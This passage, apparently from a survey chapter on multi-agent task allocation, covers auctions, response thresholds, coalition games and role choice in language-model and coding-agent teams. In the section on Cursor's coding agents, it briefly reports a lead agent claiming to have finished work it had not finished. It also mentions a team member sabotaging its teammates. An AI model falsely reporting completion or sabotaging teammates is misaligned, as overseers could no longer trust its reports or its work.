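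Some problems found in small teams should get worse as teams grow. Credit for a shared reward becomes harder to assign. DISCO chooses the requester at random, so a router in a population of 1,000 would get 1/250 as many batches as one in a population of four. Either problem could delay or prevent specialisation.

Meeting demand, by contrast, can become easier as the population grows. If a task needs 60% of the agents and each independently chooses it with probability 0.6, a team of ten will typically miss the target of six by one or two agents. A population of 1,000 will typically miss 600 by about 15, or 2.5%. A shared policy with random choices may therefore be good enough for a large population, even though it fails half the time in the two-agent XOR game. If frequent task changes would be a problem, each agent can make the random choice once and keep the result.

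A designer can find out which effects dominate by training the same system at several sizes. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with 2 to 128 agents and enlarges the grid roughly in proportion, from 14 by 14 cells for four agents to 80 by 80 for 128. On a grid of fixed size, a larger team would also be more crowded, and the designer couldn't tell whether crowding or the number of learners had changed the result.

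## Allocating tasks by bids and coalitions

Agents with thresholds can all sense that a job needs doing without knowing which of them could do it with the least effort. If ten robots notice the same broken machine, all ten may set off to repair it. By exchanging messages before anyone moves, agents can compare how much effort the job would take each of them, so one well-placed agent can go while the others stay free. A message may contain a bid, the agent's choice of team or, among language-model agents, the role it intends to take.

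### One round of an auction

In the contract net, the standard procedure, an auctioneer announces a job, free agents reply with bids, and the auctioneer awards the job to the best bidder. The auctioneer can be a permanent supervisor or one of the agents.

Suppose robots A, B and C are free to collect two parcels, and each bids the distance it would have to travel:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
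| Parcel 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Parcel 2 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

The auctioneer announces parcel 1 and awards it to A. It then announces parcel 2. A is now busy, so only B and C bid, and C wins with a bid of 10. The robots travel 14 units in total. The round takes nine messages, counting each announcement to the whole group as one.

If B had collected parcel 1 and A had collected parcel 2, the total would have been only 10. The auction would have found this arrangement if the auctioneer had announced parcel 2 first. A's low bid for parcel 1 was accurate, but it did not reflect that no other robot was close to parcel 2.

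A reserve price, the highest cost the auctioneer will accept, can prevent some of these mistakes. With a reserve price of 8, the auctioneer would reject both bids for parcel 2 and announce the parcel again when A was free.

### How repeated awards create specialists

Auctions can turn identical agents into specialists if doing one job makes the next similar job quicker. Suppose a truck factory has two paint booths, neither with a colour loaded. Each takes 5 minutes to paint a truck and 10 minutes to load a new colour. Each booth bids the number of minutes until it could finish the truck, and the lowest bid wins.

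When a red truck arrives, both booths bid 15, and A wins the tie. A white truck arrives right after. A could finish it in 30 minutes and B in 15, so B wins. For the next red truck, A bids 20 and B bids 30. As long as red and white trucks alternate, A paints the red ones and B the white ones.

This specialisation breaks down easily. If both queues are empty and four red trucks arrive together, A bids 5 for the first, 10 for the second and 15 for the third, while B bids 15 each time. They tie on the third truck, so B wins either that one or the fourth. B's bid includes the time to change to red but not the time to change back to white later.

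General Motors used a market for painting trucks that could give colour much more weight. The company kept many details secret, but Ghizzioli, Nouyan and colleagues (2004), in *An Ant-Based Algorithm for the Dynamic Task Allocation Problem*, give a published version of the bid:

bid = P × importance × (1 + C × match) / (waiting time)^L

The highest bid wins. Match is 1 if the last truck in the booth's queue is the same colour as the new one, and 0 otherwise. P, C and L are settings. When Ghizzioli and colleagues tuned them for a simulated factory, they got 7,200 for C and 2.78 for L. With those values, if two busy booths compete for a truck, the one with the matching colour wins unless the truck would wait about 24 times as long there.

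### High bids and low thresholds

In 2000 Campos and colleagues replaced this bid with a formula based on response thresholds:

score = s² / (s² + αθ² + ΔT^(2β))

Here s is the combined stimulus from all the waiting trucks of one colour, θ is the booth's threshold for that colour, ΔT is the time before it could start painting, and α and β are settings. The booth with the highest score gets the truck. Since s is the same for every booth, the winner always has the smallest αθ² + ΔT^(2β). The rule is therefore an auction in which each booth bids that sum, and a lower threshold makes its bid more competitive.

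After each award, the winner's threshold for the colour falls and every other booth's threshold for it rises. In Ghizzioli and colleagues' tuned version, thresholds ran from 1 to 500, and a single award lowered the winner's by up to 475. Winning one red truck could thus turn a booth with almost no tendency to paint red into a red specialist.

Thresholds can also determine whether an agent bids. In *Wasp-based Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination*, Cicirello and Smith liken their booths' thresholds to policies for when to bid. If several booths compete for the same truck, a contest that favours booths with shorter queues decides which one gets it.

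Agents can also divide tasks without an auctioneer by combining thresholds with costs. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes a simulation in which five mailmen collected letters from 25 zones. Nearly the same formula gave the probability that a mailman would respond to a zone, with distance in place of waiting time. With the published settings and a demand of 100, a mailman four zones away with a threshold of zero responds with a probability of 56%, while one who is one zone away with a threshold of 500 responds with a probability of 7%. When the researchers removed one mailman, another came to specialise in a zone that the removed mailman had served.

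However, the simulation set a zone's demand to zero as soon as a mailman decided to go there. On real streets, the other mailmen would still sense the uncollected letters until he arrived, unless he told them he was coming. A low threshold makes an agent likely to respond to a task, but the others know to leave the task alone only if it has been awarded to that agent.

Bids therefore correspond most closely to thresholds when exactly one agent should take each job. Foraging in the earlier population of 100 agents was a continuing task that needed about 33 of them. An auctioneer would have to divide it into 33 places, decide how long each lasted and hold new auctions whenever demand changed, while agents with thresholds need none of these steps. Auctions work better when jobs can be queued, because an agent can bid for several and plan a route between them, and thresholds offer no obvious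 way to schedule jobs.

### Markets and ants in the paint shop

The truck-painting problem became a common test of the two approaches. In *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000) considered wasp-based allocation methods to be proofs of concept whose performance had not been systematically tested. Campos and colleagues compared the market with the ant-inspired rule, using a genetic algorithm to tune both, at first to finish early and then also to make few colour changes. According to Frank and Tabor's summary in *Dynamic Scheduling and Division of Labor in Social Insects*, the two rules took about the same time, but the ant-inspired rule needed far fewer colour changes.

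Kittithreerapronchai and Anderson (2003), in *Do ants paint trucks better than chickens?*, explored the settings of both rules and found the system surprisingly easy to tune. They could remove several settings and simplify the tie-breaking rules without worsening performance. Updating thresholds globally also worked better than the local updates usual in threshold models. A global update presumably requires giving each booth information about awards to other booths, and an auction already produces that information.

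Ghizzioli and colleagues ran a larger comparison over 1,000 simulated working days. Up to 24 identical booths had to paint 2,016 trucks in about 12 colours. The trucks arrived over 420 minutes, and on about half the days the common colours became rare halfway through. Painting took 5 minutes and changing colour took 10. The table shows how many minutes each rule needed to finish all the trucks.

| Rule | Median day | Three quarters of days finished within |
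|---|---|---|
| Improved ant-inspired rule | 509 | 525 |
| Market | 531.5 | 706 |
| Cicirello and Smith's rule | 812.5 | 864 |
| Campos and colleagues' rule | 887 | 940 |
| Shortest time to clear the queue | 980 | 1,017 |

The market was faster on the best days but much slower on the bad ones. It finished within 484 minutes on a quarter of the days, compared with 497 for the improved ant-inspired rule. The rule in the last row gave each truck to the booth that could clear its queue soonest, much as in the two-booth example, and its result shows how much time can be lost by switching colours too readily.

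Most of the improvement to Cicirello and Smith's rule came from adjusting each booth's thresholds according to the last truck in its queue. The original rule used the truck being painted, even though several trucks of another colour might be waiting behind it. The change cut the median from 812.5 to 526 minutes. The market had always used the colour of the last truck, so much of the apparent difference between ants and markets came from the information each rule used.

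The market also lost its advantage when booths differed in how fast they painted each colour. In a second set of 1,000 days, half the booths took 3 minutes to paint some colours and 9 minutes to paint the others, and the rest did the reverse. The market's median rose to 906 minutes, compared with 548 for the improved ant-inspired rule and 486 when that rule also accounted for painting speed. Bids in the market include the wait before painting starts but not the painting time, so a slow booth can outbid a fast one.

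Campos and colleagues' rule did about as well as the market in a 2000 test but far worse in a 2004 test. Ghizzioli and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using few and sometimes simple cases, and in their own tests they tuned every rule for finishing time alone. A designer should therefore test both kinds of rule on the expected workload, including sudden changes in demand.

### Robots with accurate and inaccurate information

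*A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* (Kalra and Martinoli, 2006) compared the two approaches using teams of 10, 20 or 40 simulated robots. The robots dealt with events, such as machine breakdowns, scattered across a square of 100 by 100 units. A new event appeared whenever a robot dealt with one, so there were always 20. Each setting had 100 trials of 100 steps.

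In the threshold version, a robot went to the nearest event if it was closer than the expected distance between robots. In the market version, free robots bid their distance to the nearest unassigned event, and the shortest distance won. The best reserve price was the same expected distance, so at that price the two versions used the same distance cutoff and differed mainly in whether robots coordinated their choices.

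With accurate information, the market handled more events with less travel than the threshold version, because the robots did not duplicate one another's work. But the threshold version needed no messages, while in the market each robot sent a bid for every event and received notice of every award. With 40 robots and 20 events, this could mean 800 bids and 800 notices in one round.

The market's advantage shrank when robots misjudged their own positions. Once the standard deviation of the error exceeded about 8 units, both versions dealt with the same number of events. Robots were typically about 12 units from the nearest event, so an 8-unit error could easily change which robot seemed closest. Errors in the positions of events had almost the same effect. Kalra and Martinoli conclude that a market may not justify the extra resources it needs when information is poor. Market robots still travelled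 less when there were at least as many robots as events, which would matter if batteries were the main constraint.

A short communication range did much less harm. Forty robots did as well as possible with a range of 10 to 15 units, because the robots competing for an event were usually close together. With no communication, each robot was the only bidder in its own auction, so the market worked the same way as the threshold rule but required more computation.

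These simulations treated robots as moving points, without collisions or motor errors. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let each robot take only one event at a time, so the market could not benefit from planning routes through several events. *New task allocation methods for robotic swarms* objects to markets more broadly, because auctioneers, explicit assignments and long-distance messages make a swarm harder to enlarge and less robust.

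### Choosing teams as a game

Agents can also exchange messages without an auctioneer, by announcing which task they have joined. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, treat this as a game in which agents choose teams. A game of this kind is called hedonic when, as *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (2010) explains, an agent's payoff depends only on who is in its own team. In the anonymous version, only the team's size matters. Jang and colleagues make these assumptions:

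- Each agent does at most one task, and staying idle is worth zero.
- An agent knows how much it values each task at each team size, but not how much others do.
- For any given task, an agent never prefers a larger team to a smaller one.
- Agents change teams one at a time.
- Messages can travel from any agent to any other, through intermediaries if necessary.

Agents may value tasks differently, for example because they are closer to some than to others. Each agent in turn moves to the team it most prefers, if that is strictly better than its current one. The process ends when no agent would gain by moving alone, which is called Nash stability.

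To see why the process must end, suppose that some agents have already settled and another arrives and joins its favourite task. Only the agents already on that task may now want to leave, since no other team has grown. If one leaves, the team returns to its earlier size and the rest are content. The agent that left joins another team, where the same thing may happen.

The newcomer chose its team at the larger size, so once a teammate has left, it can tolerate another arrival. The same is true of every agent that joins a team and displaces someone. No agent therefore has to move twice, and a group of k agents, including the newcomer, settles within k moves. Adding the agents one by one gives at most

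1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

moves, or 5,050 for 100 agents. Jang and colleagues show that the same limit applies if the agents start in random teams.

The limit does not hold if agents move simultaneously. Suppose two agents share one task, and each would rather work alone on a second, equally good task. If both move at once, they end up sharing the second task, and they can go back and forth indefinitely.

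Jang and colleagues make agents take turns without a planner by giving each one its own copy of the full allocation, with a count of the changes made to it and a random number. Neighbours compare copies and adopt the one with the most changes, using the random numbers to break ties. Changes on discarded copies are lost, so agents altered the surviving allocation one step at a time. But every message has to list the whole population, which is demanding in a large swarm. In simulations of up to 320 agents and 20 tasks, the number of changes stayed far below the limit. On sparse networks, though, agents needed three to four extra rounds per change to pass copies along.

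### How good the stable teams are

A stable allocation may not be the best one, but Jang and colleagues prove that it gives the agents at least half the maximum total payoff if adding an agent to a team never lowers that team's total payoff.

A small example comes close to this limit. Suppose ten agents can choose between one task worth 10 and nine tasks worth 0.99 each, and agents on the same task share its value equally. If all ten choose the large task, each gets 1, so none will leave for 0.99. Together they get 10, but they would get 18.91 with one agent on each task. The tenth agent adds nothing to the large task but still receives an equal share. A designer could avoid this by rewarding agents for what they add, as long as the rewards still meet the assumptions.

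If crowding can lower a team's total, the guarantee of at least half the best possible total no longer applies, but a designer can calculate a separate guarantee for the allocation the agents settle on. In the larger simulations, these guarantees averaged more than 60 to 70% of the best possible total. With 12 agents and three tasks, the researchers could check every allocation, and the stable teams were close to the best in almost all of 100 cases.

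The assumption that agents prefer less crowded tasks fails when a task needs a minimum team. If two robots must lift a crate together, each prefers having a partner to working alone. Jang and colleagues solve this by giving agents an artificial payoff that makes any task still short of its minimum more attractive than any that has met it. This gives every task its minimum team if there are enough agents, but it can draw agents away from more valuable work.

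The stable teams can also adjust when agents join or leave. When one agent joins, the teams become stable again in at most as many moves as there are agents. In tests that began with 160 agents and 10 tasks, adding agents caused more changes than removing them, because newcomers made teams more crowded.

Agents in stable teams keep their tasks only until conditions change. To keep useful specialists in their roles after that, a designer can subtract a retooling penalty from an agent's payoff for every task except its current one. Jang and colleagues subtract a penalty for travel in the same way, and their proof still applies if the penalties stay fixed until the agents settle into teams.

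## Letting language-model agents choose their own roles

Agents that bid for jobs or form teams need a list of jobs and a formula for what each job is worth to them. Language-model agents can instead read a description of the work, break it into jobs and propose who should do each one. The results depend on what each agent knows when it chooses a role, and on whether taking the role changes anything about the agent besides its name.

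### What a role can change

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A role can be a change to any of these:

| What the role consists of | What is different about the agent | What a change of role requires |
|---|---|---|
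| A label | Its prompt names a profession | A few new words |
| A procedure | Its prompt explains how to do the work | New instructions, which someone has to write |
| Tools and permissions | It can run certain programs or edit certain files | New access rights |
| Memory | It has notes from earlier work | Time to read another agent's notes or build up its own |
| Trained weights | Training has altered the model itself | More training, or a different set of weights |

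Mao and Perrault stored roles in weights by training adapters for their eaters and cleaners. Many popular systems instead rely mainly on prompts. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) gives the examples of MetaGPT, which assigns agents the jobs of a software team, and ChatDev, which simulates a software company.

Orogat and colleagues tested labels, procedures and a tool separately. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to write a prediction program for each of five data sets, including the Yelp reviews. The table gives F1 scores for the four classification data sets. The ranges cover the four job titles, and those in the last two columns also include the version without a title.

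| Data set | No title or other help | Job title only | Expert's procedure | Tool that describes the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 64.3–67.0 | 62.0–78.6 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 18.7–32.7 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0–100 | 38.9–41.0 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0–65.8 | 94.5–95.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

Titles helped as little on the other data sets as on the Yelp reviews, and asking the model to write its own plan first also made almost no difference. The procedure raised the score on every data set, though only slightly on EU-IT. The tool reported each column's data type and how much data was missing. It helped a lot on WiFi, but the model still had to know how to use the information. On EU-IT the tool lowered the scores, and Orogat and colleagues think it drew the model towards columns it could not use.

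The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact gains are uncertain. With the data tool, WiFi scores varied by more than 16 points from one title to another, possibly by chance. A perfect score for predicting star ratings is also suspicious, because the program may have found a column that revealed the answer.

Labels may still be useful in a team, though this experiment did not test that. A label can determine which agent does what without making any agent better at its job. The identical agents in *Theory of Scene*, for example, rarely managed to choose different actions until they had numbered labels.

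### Four ways to settle who does what

Dochkina compared ways of choosing roles in more than 20,000 task runs, with eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The study's four main protocols work like this:

- Under a coordinator, one agent reads the task and assigns a role and a phase of the work to every other agent. They then all work at the same time.
- When agents take turns, the first reads the task, picks a role and does its part. Each later agent reads everything the earlier ones have finished, then picks a role or decides not to take part.
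- When agents announce their plans, they all state an intended role at once. Each then reads the others' intentions and makes a final choice, again at the same time as the rest.
- When agents choose simultaneously, each sees which roles the others took on past tasks, but nothing about their choices for the current one.

The eight-agent comparison between a planner and its alternatives was a pilot that used GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest of four task levels. The judge model rated each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the sum of these ratings divided by 16.

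| Protocol | Model calls for N agents | Calls that must follow one another | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | N + 1 | 2 | 0.640 |
| Taking turns | N | N | 0.724 |
| Announcing plans | 2N | 2 | 0.510 |
| Simultaneous choice | N | 1 | 0.503 |

Announcing plans doubled the number of calls but barely improved on simultaneous choice. Dochkina attributes the small improvement to the fact that agents can change their intentions. The problem may be the same as when agents in a coalition game all move at once. If two agents announce that they will handle security, both may see the clash and switch, leaving nobody on security.

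The main comparison used 16 agents on multi-phase tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Each task had 10 to 20 steps across at least three areas of expertise, and later steps depended on earlier ones.

| Model behind the agents | Taking turns | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

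With Claude, the difference was about 1.7 points out of 16. It was similar with the other two models and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but no assigned roles. The comparison can't support the advice against assigned roles, because the two protocols differ in two ways. Agents taking turns chose their own roles, but they also read finished work before starting. Agents under the coordinator did neither, and not seeing earlier work is a serious handicap when one step depends on the result of another. The comparison lacks a group in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the agents then work in turn. If that group also scored about 0.875, the benefit would come from reading earlier work and not from choosing roles.

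The results call for caution because the tasks were synthetic, no humans graded the answers, and, as Dochkina acknowledges, judge models may prefer longer answers. Each comparison used the same judge throughout, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores, which varied widely between experiments. Claude scored 0.689 in a test with 32 agents in fixed structures, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971. Some models also completed fewer tasks because their providers limited the number of requests.

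### Waiting for a turn

Taking turns becomes slow in a large group. If each call takes 30 seconds, 16 agents taking turns need 8 minutes, and 256 need more than two hours. A coordinated group needs about a minute, however many agents it has.

The amount of reading grows even faster. If every agent contributes, 16 agents read 120 earlier contributions in total, while 256 agents read 32,640. An early mistake also reaches every later agent, although those agents have a chance to correct it.

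Dochkina suggests having agents work in batches, with each batch reading what the previous ones have finished. With batches of 16, a system of 256 agents would need 16 rounds, or 8 minutes. But agents in the same batch would choose their roles at the same time, so they could duplicate one another's work. One remedy would be to give each member of a batch a different part of the task, but this would bring back some central assignment.

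### Larger groups and weaker models

The average score was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger group cost 4.6 times as much to run, slightly more than the fourfold increase in agents. About 45% of the 256 agents stayed idle.

This test used only the simplest tasks, with three to five steps in one area. Sixty-four agents are already far too many for five steps, and a score of 0.964 leaves almost no room for improvement. The result shows that surplus agents did little harm to quality, but it does not show whether they would help with a larger task. The average run lengthened only from 10.9 to 13 minutes, so the agents probably did not work one at a time. In an earlier series, quality was just as steady when groups with fixed roles grew from 8 to 64 agents, so steady quality is not unique to agents that choose their own roles.

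Weaker models may need more structure. In groups of eight, Claude agents scored 0.594 when they organised themselves and 0.574 with fixed roles. GLM-5 agents also scored 0.574 with fixed roles, but 0.519 when they organised themselves. Dochkina infers that a model has to be capable enough before self-organisation helps, partly because agents must recognise when they have nothing to add. Claude agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%.

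The evidence for that threshold comes from one weaker model, GLM-5, in one set-up. In the 16-agent test, GLM-5 did better taking turns than under a coordinator, so it could choose useful roles when it had finished work to read. Before assigning fixed roles to a weaker model, a designer could try giving it more information.

### Why roles lasted in one set-up and not in another

Dochkina's role stability index was close to zero when agents chose their own roles, but much higher in another experiment where agents received subtasks according to their competence. Each agent had a skill profile that changed as it worked, so one that had done some security work was more likely to get the next security job. This is similar to threshold reinforcement, and the effect was stronger in larger groups, with the index rising from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64. But these roles came from matching agents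 to subtasks, so they are not evidence that agents left to choose freely will specialise.

Agents that took turns had no such profile. Each picked a role to suit the current task and what earlier agents had already done. If the first agent covered costs on one task and security on the next, the second had a different gap to fill each time. Agents therefore had little reason to keep the same role from one task to the next.

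Comparing names probably also overstates how much roles changed. Groups of 64 agents came up with 5,010 names, barely more than the 5,006 from groups of eight, and over half the names in the larger groups appeared only once. An agent that checks everyone's work might call itself a "compliance reviewer" on one task and a "risk auditor" on the next. An index that compares names would count this as a complete change of role, even though the agent did the same job both times. To test whether roles really changed, a researcher could remove the names, sort the agents' contributions by function and calculate the mutual information between agent and function.

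Agents with lasting memories can keep a role for longer. In Project Sid (2024), an influential early demonstration, large groups of language-model agents operated in the video game Minecraft and developed specialised roles that no one had assigned. It mainly tested whether roles and shared customs would appear, and is much weaker evidence about whether such roles get work done better than assigned ones.

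Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, give a small example of a role that depends on memory. They placed 20 agents around a simulated bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The agents all ran on GPT-4o and began without memories, but at each step every agent wrote itself a note of up to 280 characters to read at the next step. Most agents pursued their own enjoyment, but in one run Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room and told the others why. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a habit can persist when every agent uses the same model.

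In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents developed a stable division of labour without a coordinator. An index measured how fixed this division was. It levelled off at 0.972 when agents had equal skills, but rose faster and reached 0.985 when their skills were complementary. Language-model agents can therefore specialise or keep changing roles, depending on what they carry over from one task to the next.

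### Removing and replacing agents

Dochkina also disrupted groups of 32 agents by removing agents at random, removing a "hub" agent, or changing the model used by a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one iteration after each disruption.

These tests were fairly mild. Every agent was connected to every other, so the hub had no more connections than any other agent, and a group of 32 can probably lose one member without much harm. The set-up with skill profiles had the highest resilience index, 0.959, but its quality scores did not vary, so the scoring may have been too coarse to detect any damage.

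In the pilot, groups that took turns had a resilience score of 0.829, compared with 0.774 for groups with a coordinator and less than 0.6 for the other two protocols. This is encouraging for roles that exist only in a prompt, since any remaining agent can take them over. It is less relevant to roles that depend on access or memory. If the only agent with permission to use a database fails, another agent cannot replace it by adopting its title.

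### Where self-organised teams fall short

Simultaneous choice also worked badly in other experiments from 2026. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming projects with 20 subtasks each. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in another they let the agents claim subtasks themselves and message one another.

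The median team with assigned subtasks finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, but the median self-organised team was only 0.88 times as fast. Self-organised agents edited the same file at once, replaced one another's work and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for assigned teams.

Self-organised teams did cope better with slow members, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished work. The slowest agent typically kept the others waiting for 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64 seconds in assigned teams. The researchers had already divided up the work for the assigned teams, so the comparison leaves out the time a planner would need. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test having agents take turns, so their results don't contradict Dochkina's main finding.

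Agents may not let the expert among them decide, even when they know which one it is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one exercise, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had all the expert information. The team's error was 79% higher than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did. Agents tended to compromise between the expert's ranking and everyone else's. Across three exercises of this kind, teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents.

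Pappu and colleagues tested teams of different models on five sets of questions. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have achieved by always following the best member for each question, which is a demanding standard because the best member changes from question to question. Compared with the best single model overall, the teams were at most two percentage points behind on four of the five sets and 10.5 points behind on the fifth. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four sets.

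These agents were all answering the same question rather than dividing up a job, but the result matters for any team whose members choose their own roles. An agent that takes the role of security expert contributes little if the others treat its judgement as one opinion among many. Compromising did help protect teams from sabotage, and they lost little accuracy when one member was working against them.

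### Coding teams with and without planners

The largest teams of this kind write software, and the companies that run them have reached different conclusions about planners. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, began with agents of equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin recounts that the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, using a lock so that only one could change it at a time. They held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock made the system more reliable, but agents still chose small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

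Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Fortune (2026) reported in January that hundreds of agents working this way had written over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Not every hierarchy worked. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes an early version with a fixed plan that had to wait for its slowest worker. A later version gave a single lead agent so many duties that the agent stopped handing out enough work and said it had finished when it hadn't. In the final design, planners can pass part of their area to sub-planners, and each worker has its own copy of the code and reports back when it is done.

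Cursor also changed its models and prompts along the way, so this history is not a controlled comparison. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a test in which an older and a newer version of the system rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program. Planners sometimes built the same component in different places without knowing it, much as agents do when they choose their roles simultaneously. The newer version recorded design decisions in shared documents and had a neutral agent settle conflicting edits. With one model, the older version had more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours, while the newer one stayed below 1,000.

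Roles can save money when they determine which model does each job. In the same test, a team with a powerful model for planning and a cheap one for the workers cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both jobs. Both teams eventually passed every test.

Anthropic had more success without a planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file for it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The method may have worked partly because these agents did not have to queue for one shared file, as Cursor's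 had. They also had a newer model and a long list of failing tests, each of which was a separate job.

Failing tests are a stimulus, like hungry larvae in an ant colony, because they show where work is needed and disappear once an agent has done it. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the tests no longer divided the work among them. The kernel was one large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, like a population with identical thresholds. Carlini solved the problem by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that different agents met different bugs.

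Carlini still assigned some roles by hand. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he had one agent merge duplicate code, while others worked on documentation and the overall design. Duplicate code doesn't make a test fail, so agents that look for failing tests get no signal to clean it up.

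## Keeping allocation stable as the population grows

Carlini's 16 agents overwrote one another's changes because they all responded to the same bug. This kind of mistake gets worse as the population grows, because more agents respond to each signal. But random errors tend to cancel out in a larger population, and an agent is more likely to be free to fill a gap. Whether growth helps depends mainly on what the agents can sense, how soon they see the effect of one another's choices, and how much spare capacity they have.

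### How long it takes to fill every task

Radeva and colleagues calculated how many rounds a population needs to get from any starting allocation to one that meets every demand. Their agents are identical and have no memory. After each round, an agent learns whether its work was useful. If 40 agents work on a task with a demand of 30, then 30 of them learn that their work was useful and stay on the task. The other ten, along with any idle agents, are each offered a task to try in the next round.

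The researchers compared three kinds of offer. In the table, T is the number of tasks, Φ is the total deficit at the start, δ is the acceptable risk of not finishing in time, c is the spare capacity, and K is a constant that can differ from row to row.

| Task on offer | Upper limit on the number of rounds | Limit for 10 tasks, a deficit of 100, 95% confidence and no spare agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any task, at random | K × (T/c) × (ln Φ + ln 1/δ) | K × 76 |
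| Any unmet task, at random | T, or K × (ln Φ + ln 1/δ) if that is lower | At most 10 |
| An unmet task, with larger deficits more likely | T, or K × (1/c) × (ln Φ + ln 1/δ) if that is lower | At most 10 |

For random offers, the calculation is (10/c)(ln 100 + ln 20), which gives about 76 rounds when c is 1, and about 38 when there are twice as many agents as the tasks need. These figures leave out the constant. Radeva and colleagues' numerical examples correspond to a constant of 8, so the guaranteed limits are about 608 and 304 rounds.

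Filling a task can take a long time because the last few agents may keep trying the wrong tasks. Suppose nine of ten tasks are full, the tenth is short of 100 agents, and exactly 100 agents are looking for work. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance per round of trying the right task, it takes 72 rounds to be 95% sure that the tenth task is full.

Spare agents can help more than the formula implies. If the ten tasks need 1,000 agents in total and the population has 2,000, 1,100 agents are looking for work. About 110 of them try the understaffed task in the first round, which is usually enough to fill it. The formula gives a more conservative estimate because it also covers the case where no agents are working at the start.

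Offering agents only unmet tasks works much better because no agent is ever sent to a full task. There are always at least as many agents looking for work as places to fill, so if they all go to unmet tasks, they must fill at least one. Otherwise every unmet task would have received fewer agents than it lacked, which would mean there were fewer agents than places. Ten tasks therefore take at most ten rounds, however the agents happen to be distributed among them.

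Radeva and colleagues estimate that if 5,000 honeybees had to switch to fighting a predator, they would need up to 708 rounds if they tried tasks at random, but at most ten if they could sense which tasks were short of workers. Favouring the tasks with the largest shortages would reduce the maximum only to about six. How much this matters depends on the length of a round. If each round lasts a few seconds, 700 rounds take most of an hour, and the attack may be over by then.

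A designer can also save time by accepting a small deficit. If filling 90% of the missing places is enough, the expression for random offers becomes (10/c)(ln 10 + ln 20), or about 53/c rounds, however large the original deficit was.

### Why the number of agents hardly matters

Population size does not appear in any of these limits. If the population and the deficit both grow tenfold, the figure for random offers rises only from 76 to 99, and the limit for unmet tasks stays at ten rounds.

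Several assumptions make this possible. Demand grows in proportion to the population, so c stays the same, while the number of tasks stays fixed. Agents do not interfere with one another, and demand doesn't change while they search. Every agent finds out within one round whether its work was useful, however many others are working. Most importantly, only the surplus agents learn that they aren't needed, so the agents on a task never all leave at once.

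Growth can undermine any of these assumptions. A robot takes longer to cross a larger warehouse, so each round lasts longer even if the number of rounds stays the same. The number of tasks may grow too. Brood care is one task if workers can quickly see which larvae need food. If they have to check every larva, each larva is in effect a separate task, and a search by random offers takes longer in a larger colony.

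The population can still reduce its total deficit to z or less when up to z agents per round get the wrong answer about whether their work was useful, provided that tasks with larger deficits are offered more often. Spare agents also make up for some distortion in how often each task is offered.

### How many agents have to switch

A population can meet every demand but switch more agents between tasks than necessary. *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* considers agents that know every demand exactly and may each follow a different rule, but cannot communicate or remember anything. An agent's task therefore depends only on the current demands. When one unit of demand moves from one task to another, ideally only one agent would switch.

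Two agents and three tasks are enough to show that this isn't always possible. Suppose that demand changes as follows and only one agent switches each time:

| Agents that tasks 1, 2 and 3 need | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | A | B | Nobody |
| 1, 0, 1 | A | Nobody | B |
| 0, 1, 1 | Nobody | A | B |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | A | Nobody |

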